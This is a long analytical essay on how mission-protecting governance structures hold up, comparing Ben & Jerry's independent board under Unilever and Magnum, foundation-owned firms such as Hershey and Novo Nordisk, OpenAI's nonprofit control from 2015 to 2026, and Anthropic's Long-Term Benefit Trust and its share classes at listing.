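Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice-cream company in Vermont in 1978. When they sold shares to the public in 1984, they kept control through a dual-class structure. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. Unilever bought the whole company in 2000, which ended the founders' voting control, and in exchange accepted a board it could not choose.

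Fried and Reiter describe a board of eleven seats, two of which Unilever filled. The other nine directors, known as Class I directors, elected one another and their successors, and only a majority of them could remove one. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged to be inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled everything else, including finances, operations and the choice of chief executive. The Class I directors could therefore veto some decisions, but the people who carried out those decisions worked for a chief executive appointed by Unilever.

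No dispute became public for about two decades. The directors released flavours to support progressive causes, and they considered suing Unilever more than once. They also say they stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. If that is right, the board changed at least one important decision, so the arrangement persisted in function as well as in form in those years.

In July 2020 the board of Ben & Jerry's told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. A year later the company announced that it would stop selling there. Avi Zinger had sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, and the company said it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement also promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that sentence against the board's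 wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their powers. The historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability, charity and ingredients, and the company's charter calls the mission "nonpartisan". The directors thought the decision fell within their responsibility for the mission. The 2000 agreement allowed the mission to evolve as long as it remained consistent with its history. If Fried and Reiter are right, this was conversion, the use of an old rule for a new purpose. The dispute also shows how much a vaguely worded mission can come to depend on who interprets it. The first Class I directors had come from the old company's board, but twenty years later their successors had chosen one another. Anuradha Mittal, who also ran a nonprofit research institute, became the board's chair in 2018.

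More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, but the company published disappointing results at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to the Ben & Jerry's dispute.

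Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name. The directors, who could no longer end sales there as they had wanted, sued Unilever a week later and settled in December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal chose, unless it reasonably objected to them. It did object, and an arbitrator upheld its first refusal. In November 2024 the directors sued again, over the donations and over social media posts that they said Unilever had blocked.

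In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. During the split, Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, including years already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining Class I directors refused and resigned, leaving only the two directors appointed by the owner. The charter, which normally ranks above the bylaws, gave Class I directors the right to elect one another, but Magnum used the bylaws to change who could be a director.

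On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. The judge ruled that the board's powers did not include "the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", as quoted in Inklebarger's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors therefore could not enforce, in the company's name, the responsibilities that the 2000 agreement had given them. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), so a court may yet rule against Magnum on them.

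Magnum did not wait for that decision, and within days Ben & Jerry's had named three new independent directors and said it would replace its charitable foundation. Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (2026) reports that Cohen considered the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. In September Magnum accused Mittal of fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

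The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year from the company, may not outlast 2026. The 2000 agreement guaranteed donations for only ten years, but they continued until June 2025, when Unilever stopped them because, it said, the trustees were resisting an audit. In July 2026, Magnum described itself as "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). By December, the foundation was saying that it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum disputes this account. Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, also reports that the brand has annual revenue of more than $1 billion and that its sales grew by about 9% in 2026, so customers have evidently not deserted it over the loss of its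 old board.

### Did the guardians fail?

van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, reached a fairly hopeful conclusion from the same history a few months before Magnum removed the directors. The formal control rights, above all the make-up of the board, had proved "surprisingly resilient" and much more effective than contractual promises. There is something in this. The promises about donations and public statements broke down first, and the board kept its majority for 25 years. But it kept that majority partly because Unilever had not tried to change the eligibility rules. Once an owner did try, the board emptied within weeks.

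Fried and Reiter consider the arrangement a failure and draw a general argument from it. They argue that a mission such as social justice has no measure like profit, so a company cannot pay its guardians according to how well they serve the mission, and investors cannot replace them. Fried and Reiter particularly fear that guardians will harm investors and defeat their own purpose at the same time. They know of only two other companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission plainly conflicts with profit: OpenAI, which they count as a second failure, and Anthropic, whose investors can remove the guardians with a large enough majority. They expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot remove.

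Three companies are very few to generalise from, and any judgement of failure depends on what one counts. Fried and Reiter judge the directors mainly by the dispute over Israel, which is fair for the years after 2021 but gives little weight to a factory that may have stayed open or to two decades of donations. The harm to Unilever's investors is also uncertain. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

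Their account is more convincing about how the guardians lost. Repealing the 2000 agreement would have required the directors' consent, but Unilever and Magnum didn't need to repeal it. They used the powers they still had under it over the chief executive, the settlement of lawsuits, the money and the bylaws. British and American share ownership had the same weakness, since pension funds could become dominant without any manager's permission.

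### Foundations that own companies

Other organizations with a mission have controlled large companies for much longer. In 1918, Milton Hershey gave his shares in his chocolate company to a trust for a boarding school, and the trust still has roughly 80% of the votes and appoints every director. The Carlsberg Foundation, which supports scientific research, has owned or controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

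Fried and Reiter explain these cases by the companies' missions. The Hershey trustees must pay for the school, so they want the company to make money, as other shareholders do. The Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to support medical research, diabetes hospitals, and wider scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The last three aims require dividends. Bosch and Patagonia avoid conflict between mission and investors in another way, since mission bodies control them and they have no outside investors. None of these companies has investors who would gain much by removing the controller for the sake of profit.

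The foundation may still use its power forcefully. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and all its other independent directors announced they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation. The company was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted faster and more extensive changes to the board. The dispute was about how to run a successful business, and shareholders who disliked the outcome had no reason to fear that the foundation had stopped caring about profits.

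In a study of Danish companies, *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation ownership changed less often than other forms of ownership. Foundation-owned companies also survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that such companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's. This suggests that the overlap between OpenAI's two boards may hurt the company commercially as well as threaten its mission.

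Survivorship bias can make foundation ownership look more durable than it was when researchers study only old companies. Suppose that 100 companies begin under a foundation's control, and half abandon that structure within ten years. Thirty years later, 20 of the companies that kept it still exist, but only 5 of those that dropped it. A researcher who looks only at the 25 survivors will find the original structure at 80% of them, even though only half of the original 100 kept it. Following every company from the start avoids this error, but the results could still mislead, because founders may give foundations only companies that were likely to last anyway, such as profitable breweries with little debt.

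Hershey's structure nearly ended in 2002, when the trustees decided to sell the company so that the school would no longer depend on a single investment. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might harm the town, and the trustees soon abandoned the plan. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) estimates from the share price that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth.

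This near miss complicates Fried and Reiter's explanation. The trustees and the other shareholders largely agreed, as the theory predicts, but they agreed on ending the trust's control. The structure survived because an official who represented neither group could go to court. Investors have less reason to attack a controller whose mission needs profits, but that need may also give the controller a reason to sell.

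### Which terms last?

Cost explains part of the difference between lasting and short-lived terms, but only in combination with the position of whoever can block a change.

| Term | Cost to other owners | Who can block its removal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered boards at the largest companies | Investors came to see it as high | Directors, who need those investors' votes | Most disappeared within two decades |
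| Takeover defences in general | Tends to rise as the company ages | Directors, usually under less pressure | Companies rarely remove them |
| Founders' extra votes | Tends to rise as the company ages | Founders, who benefit from them | They usually last until the founder leaves or a set date arrives |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Low until 2021, then high | Directors with no budget, staff or right to sue in the company's name | The owner forced them out after 25 years |
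| Hershey's controlling trust | Usually low, but high in 2002 | Trustees, and a state official who can go to court | It has lasted for more than a century |

Takeover defences and founders' voting rights have often lasted after becoming expensive, so a high cost is not enough to end a rule. In both cases, the people who can veto a change benefit personally from keeping the rule. Mission guardians usually have no comparable benefit, and the law often forbids them from having one. This may make them harder to buy off, but it also means they have less to lose by giving up. They depend more on others for money, information and legal help, and at Ben & Jerry's they depended on the company they were supposed to restrain.

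An outside enforcer can make up for some of this weakness. Hershey had a state attorney general with authority over charitable trusts, while Ben & Jerry's had no such enforcer because its guardians' powers came from a private agreement. But official protection can depend on politics. The attorney general was seeking votes in a state where the chocolate factory was a large employer, and he might have shown less interest in a trust whose beneficiaries lived elsewhere.

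A rule's age alone is a poor guide to its safety. By 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board had existed for 21 years, long enough for the board and the company's owner to develop shared expectations and learn to settle disputes privately. But nobody outside the company seems to have come to depend on the board's veto in a way that would have made it hard to remove. The veto's first public use set off a conflict in which the owner repeatedly found ways around it. The board was no harder to defeat after 21 years than it would have been after five, and the brand at stake had become more valuable.

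## How much of OpenAI's founding structure has survived?

State officials oversee OpenAI's nonprofit and can go to court to protect its purpose. They have the same power over Hershey's trust, but not over the independent board at Ben & Jerry's. Largely because of these officials, OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints every director of the company. But since 2015, OpenAI has taken on investors, removed the limits on what they can earn, and replaced most of the people who sat on its board before the 2023 crisis.

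### 2015: a charity without owners

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes, committed it to fund AI research for the public's benefit and seek to open-source the results "when applicable". The founders said they wanted to advance AI without needing to earn a financial return.

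The directors chose their own successors, and there were no shareholders to overrule them. The directors owed their legal duties to the nonprofit's purpose. In Delaware, usually only a fellow director or the attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, and donors cannot. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

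These rules required little sacrifice at first, since OpenAI relied on donations and had no profits to dispute. Musk, an important early funder, left the board in 2018. OpenAI said he was recruiting AI staff for his car company, Tesla, and wanted to avoid a conflict of interest.

### 2019: investors under a cap

The directors soon concluded that donations would not pay for the research they planned. In 2019, to take $1 billion from Microsoft, they moved the business and its employees into a new for-profit subsidiary, in which staff and investors could hold a stake. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to put its investors' interests first.

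OpenAI limited investors' returns to at most 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. It advised investors to think of their investment as something like a donation and warned that the mission came before profit. It also reserved the commercial rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit, defining AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

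The cap on investors' returns was loose. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion, so a cap at the maximum multiple of 100 would have limited its returns only above $1.3 trillion, which it could have reached only if OpenAI had become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

Legal control did not change hands in 2019, and the same people continued to exercise it. But the directors now governed a business whose staff and largest supplier stood to gain from its growth. Fried and Reiter note that the mission statement also changed, dropping the phrase about financial return and setting the goal of building AGI that is safe and benefits all of humanity.

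### November 2023: the directors use their power

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the research organisation RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. At noon the board told Altman on a video call that it was removing him as chief executive and as a director. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest.

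The directors' motives remain uncertain. Fried and Reiter think the directors worried, at least in part, that Altman was commercialising products too quickly and telling them too little, but personal tensions may also have contributed.

Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, heard the news only minutes before it became public. It declared its confidence in OpenAI and Murati the same day, while privately pressing for Altman's return. Other investors also pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. This was legally defensible, because the directors' duty was to the mission and not to the company's investors.

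On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman and now publicly regretted it.

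The board backed down on 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed, and two new directors joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Murati and Sutskever later left OpenAI to start rival companies.

The employees had money at stake. *Amoral Drift* points out that investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing the stock at zero. When such a sale went through in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. But the letter doesn't show why employees signed it. They might have done so even without a financial stake, because they trusted Altman or because the board had explained so little.

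Sam Altman's firing and reinstatement in November 2023 left the nonprofit's formal powers unchanged. The only new right was Microsoft's right to send an observer to board meetings, which it gave up in 2024 because of antitrust concerns. But the board's membership changed, and so did people's idea of what a board could do against the wishes of the company's staff.

### December 2024 to May 2025: a plan to end nonprofit control

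Thirteen months after the crisis, OpenAI proposed to give up the structure. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits, and the nonprofit would own a "significant" stake in it but no longer control it. OpenAI argued that donations and capped returns could not cover the cost of developing AGI, and at least one large investor had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

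Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the idea got out. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman rejected it, but the offer gave the officials a public figure to compare with whatever the nonprofit would receive.

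OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would keep control. According to Fried and Reiter, a notice to employees attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, whose approval OpenAI needed. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and Bonta.

### October 2025: the attorneys general's terms

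OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained a number of commitments:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests at all.
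- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and it can stop the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Within a year, one more Foundation director had to stay off that board.
- The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote for directors.

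The California Attorney General added some practical rights for the Foundation. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, though the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

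Holders of two thirds of the shares outside the Foundation also gained the right to remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter doubt that this will matter, since the Foundation can fill the empty seats with whomever it likes. Two thirds would also be hard to reach. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and other investors and employees held 47%. If each share has one vote, Microsoft had about 36% of the votes outside the Foundation, so the other shareholders could not have removed anyone without its support.

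The terms also allow the Foundation's board to give up the special shares. The agreement with California requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a weakening of those shares. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. The agreement can also end if both sides consent.

### What the nonprofit gave up

In the restructuring, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the profit caps. In exchange it received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant (a right to further shares). It will get significantly more shares from the warrant only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which is about 17% a year.

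To see roughly how different the two claims are, suppose the capped investors and employees together could have received the first $1 trillion and the nonprofit everything after that. The $1 trillion figure is invented, and the last column leaves out the warrant.

| Total value for all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
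| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit now does better if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but much worse if AGI produces wealth on the scale that OpenAI's founders had in mind. Critics who object to the price are mainly concerned with the AGI case. Transformer reported one estimate that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI had stressed beforehand that a stake of over $100 billion would make the nonprofit one of the best-funded philanthropic organisations in the world, which is true but does not show that the stake was large enough.

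The new stake may also influence how the Foundation behaves, because the Foundation now gains from every increase in the company's value. Previously, it gained only if the company was extremely successful. OpenAI describes this change as aligning incentives. The change also makes the Foundation a little more like the Hershey trustees, who need their company to make money.

| Founding feature | 2015 | 2019 | Since October 2025 |
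|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit ran everything itself | It controlled the subsidiary | It controls the company through special shares that its board can give up |
| Profit caps | No investors to cap | At most 100 times the investment | None |
| Duty to the mission | The directors' only duty | Ahead of profit in all decisions | The only duty on safety and security; one of three interests to balance elsewhere |
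| Who picks directors | The directors themselves | The same directors governed both bodies | The Foundation's directors pick one another and the company's board |
| Nonprofit's economic share | Everything | Whatever exceeded the caps | 26% at closing, plus a warrant |

The duty to the mission has narrowed more than the table suggests. Under the 2019 structure, it applied to every decision. Now directors may put profit first on anything unconnected with safety or security, if they have weighed the alternatives. Fried and Reiter, who take the investors' side, see little protection for profit in the new rules, because directors could equally give it a weight of a third or a fifth. Because the duty permits almost any weight, it does not protect the mission either.

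OpenAI has reworded its mission again, and it is now to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) reports in *Harvard Law* that critics objected to the removal of "safely". Fried told her that the removal would make little difference, because the attorneys general had required a focus on safety anyway. The mission statement that Fried and Reiter quote from the company's charter also omits the 2015 open-source commitment.

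### 2026: a verdict and a postponed listing

Musk first sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a founding agreement and betraying the nonprofit's mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft. He withdrew the case that June and filed a similar one in August. By then he owned a competing AI company, so he also had a commercial reason to want OpenAI's plans to fail.

A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, after a trial in which former directors testified that Altman had misled them. The verdict left OpenAI's governance unchanged and did not establish that OpenAI has kept to its mission. In practice, it leaves enforcement mainly to the two attorneys general, where Delaware law had put it in 2015.

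OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock market listing but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He gave work on safety and alignment as the reason (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*).

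If that was the whole reason, the mission outweighed money in a very large decision, but there may have been other reasons. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors showed less interest in a private funding round than OpenAI had hoped. In September, OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it sought at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

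That valuation of the whole company is still below the $1.3 trillion that Microsoft alone could have received under a hundredfold cap. So if Microsoft's cap was that high, removing it has not yet changed the paper value of Microsoft's stake. The cap would have begun to matter only if OpenAI's returns grew much larger, which is the situation it was meant for.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because new shareholders could not vote away its special shares. But a low valuation could threaten that control. Fried told Gioino that if the structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms.

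### Which of these events was a critical juncture?

A critical juncture requires a real choice, a narrowing of options afterwards, and a mechanism that keeps them narrow. OpenAI's founding in 2015 fits this definition fairly well. The early backers included Musk, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, who knew how to finance an ordinary start-up, so a for-profit company was clearly possible. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic as a for-profit company. Nothing forced OpenAI's founders to set up a charity, although they may not have come close to choosing differently.

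The directors' options did narrow afterwards. In 2016 they could probably have wound up a small research charity and started again as a company without much opposition. By 2025 they were dealing with two attorneys general and claims worth more than $100 billion. The options narrowed because charity law requires a fair price for charitable assets, so the cost of buying out a charity, unlike legal fees, rises with the value of what it owns. This is one of the few ways the cost of removing a founding rule can keep pace with the money its removal would release.

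The 2019 restructuring is a weaker case. OpenAI would probably have taken some form of investment whoever was on the board, because the directors had decided to compete in a field that donations could not pay for. Once investors and employees held stakes, the options narrowed, and returning to a pure nonprofit became almost unthinkable. But the profit cap, the most original feature of 2019, never became hard to remove. No one outside the nonprofit had any reason to defend it, and the attorneys general accepted its removal while insisting that the nonprofit keep control.

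Whether November 2023 was a critical juncture depends on the outcome being examined. It was not one for the nonprofit's legal right to appoint directors, because nobody tried to abolish that right. It was a near miss for the company itself, because the directors could have held out and lost almost the entire staff.

The events of 2023 may have been a critical juncture for the nonprofit's practical power over the chief executive, or they may have confirmed a path already taken. *Amoral Drift* supports the second view, suggesting that employees and Microsoft were already stronger than the board when it acted, and that the directors misjudged this. If so, another board would also have lost, perhaps a few days later. This view has some merit because Microsoft controlled the computers that OpenAI ran on, and Altman had said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without them.

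Yet the result was less certain than it looks in hindsight. Microsoft at first publicly backed the new leadership, and the directors held firm for two days under heavy pressure before Sutskever changed sides. The board might have faced fewer than 700 signatures if it had explained its reasons to the staff. The nonprofit's directors choose their successors, so a change of membership in one week can influence appointments for decades. Fried and Reiter presume that the new directors were chosen partly because people expected them to behave differently from the old ones.

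On balance, November 2023 looks like a critical juncture for who sits on the board and, through them, for how readily the board would oppose its chief executive. Drift had probably made the directors' defeat likely, but it had not settled who would replace them. Dividing the length of the effect (three years so far) by the length of the juncture (five days) gives a score of about 220. This is higher than the score for January 1933, mostly because the crisis was so short.

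Nonprofit control of OpenAI nearly ended in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had announced a plan to end it, investors wanted the plan, and the directors had not stood in the way. The plan failed because two attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta, would not accept it. OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit in 2015 probably did not make their refusal legally inevitable, since other attorneys general might have settled for a larger payment, and these two did accept the end of the profit cap. A second attempt would now be somewhat harder because the written terms require OpenAI to warn both states in advance, though how much harder depends on whether future attorneys general care about preserving nonprofit control.

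### Constraint or drift?

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI freely chose only its original nonprofit form. In their account, every later structure was the best that people could manage within the limits of that choice, and no one thought the result ideal. They conclude that the arrangement arose from the nonprofit origin and "can’t easily be discarded".

*Amoral Drift* appeared before May 2025, when OpenAI reversed its plan to end nonprofit control. It argues that the structure had already stopped working as designed, though it was still formally in place.

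Fried and Reiter's account has held up better on the legal structure, because commercial pressure removed the profit cap but could not remove the nonprofit, even though the company's leaders favoured removing it. The *Harvard Law Review* note focused on employees, suppliers and investors, and gave little weight to the officials who proved decisive.

The evidence on function favours the note, though less strongly than critics suggest. After the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit did try once, in November 2023, and failed. That failure supports Weissman's view better than a record of no attempts would have, since a board that never openly intervenes may be getting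 its way in private.

OpenAI says that its nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit. In *Built to benefit everyone*, it calls the new arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The claim about control accurately describes the nonprofit's legal rights, but it leaves out the week in which the nonprofit could not uphold its most important decision and the five months in which OpenAI planned to end that control.

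Not For Private Gain published five indicators for judging, over the following year, whether OpenAI was using the structure to serve its charitable purpose. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised to remove only one of the seven from that board, the minimum that the attorneys general required. If OpenAI had wanted an independent Foundation, it would probably have promised to remove more.

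Fried and Reiter expect little resistance from the Foundation in the near future. Competitors have caught up, so restraint at OpenAI alone would protect the public less than it once might have. If the Foundation stopped a project, engineers could take it elsewhere, and the Foundation would lose money that its directors could otherwise give away. Fried and Reiter disagree with *Amoral Drift* mainly about the longer term. Because the directors keep their legal powers and choose their successors, a future board could use those powers in ways that nobody now expects, as happened at Ben & Jerry's after two quiet decades.

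OpenAI's nonprofit origin has therefore determined who holds power at the company, but not whether they use it. The clearest evidence that the nonprofit's oversight function had also survived would be a refusal that cost the company substantial money, such as the safety committee halting a major release against management's wishes. The staff's response would matter as much as the decision, since staff pressure reversed the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023.

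## How has Anthropic's structure changed since its founding?

OpenAI started as a charity and later had to fit investors into it. Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, took investors from the beginning. They also created a trust to guard the company's mission and gave it the right to elect most of the board, although, as Fried told Gioino, they "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted". When the company listed its shares in November 2026, the founders also gave themselves a majority of the shareholder vote.

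### From a committee to a trust

Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since 2021, so its directors may turn down money for the sake of its public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

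The founders also wanted someone to hold directors to the public purpose. The documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. Until then, lawyers worked on the arrangement, looking for ways it could be defeated and revising it. When the Series C funding round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave it to the new Long-Term Benefit Trust. Investors in that round and later ones got their own board seat, meant to represent them "into the future".

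Anthropic justified the trust with an argument about externalities, the costs and benefits that a company imposes on people who have no contract with it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but members of the general public, such as people living under a drone company's flight path, cannot. The larger the externalities, the less the public can rely on a system in which only shareholders elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic expected AI to have larger externalities than any earlier technology, and expected the law to lag behind. The trust was meant to make sure that the company's leaders had reasons to, for example, check a new model carefully for catastrophic risks even when a rival might release one first. Anthropic did not want it to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

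The lawyers who designed the trust described its workings for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive before electing their successors. They can ask the company for information and staff time, but it can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

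The trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust's terms, and it gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers' account doesn't mention any public official who can do so. State attorneys general blocked the sale of Hershey and the plan to end nonprofit control at OpenAI, but at Anthropic the clearest right to go to court belongs to the company and its stockholders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain.

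### When did the trust get its majority?

The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It would have a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic said it was going slowly because the design was an experiment that might need correcting, and because a young company works best when few people have to agree. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the charter by the blog AI Lab Watch, expected the trust to gain its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November.

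The trust appears to have gained a board majority about seventeen months after it became entitled to elect one. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, in a notice reproduced in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The board had grown to seven seats by then, and Narasimhan appears to have become the trust's fourth serving director.

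The trust soon lost its majority on the board. One of its four directors resigned in May, and the seat was still empty when loops listed the board in early October. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors: Narasimhan; Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust kept all its powers, but it went without a majority for more than four months because the trustees had not filled the vacancy. Thelen thought theories of path dependence overlooked this kind of upkeep.

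Earlier versions of the charter also limited the trust's directors. According to loops, certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. With three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%), the trust's directors would have needed one more vote to act against the investors' director. By September 2026 this rule was no longer in the charter, though something similar may have remained in a private agreement with investors.

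### The founders' share

Until 2026, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. In August, they were preparing to create some to protect themselves from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. By September, the company was asking its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's charter amendment that month did not include the founders' share. It mainly made housekeeping changes before the listing, such as combining the trust's thousand shares into one.

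Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The disclosure that Anthropic had filed on 26 October set out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
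| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The founders hold a majority of the general vote, which covers most matters that shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust chooses the other directors, who make up a majority of the board, so together the founders and the trust can elect every director.

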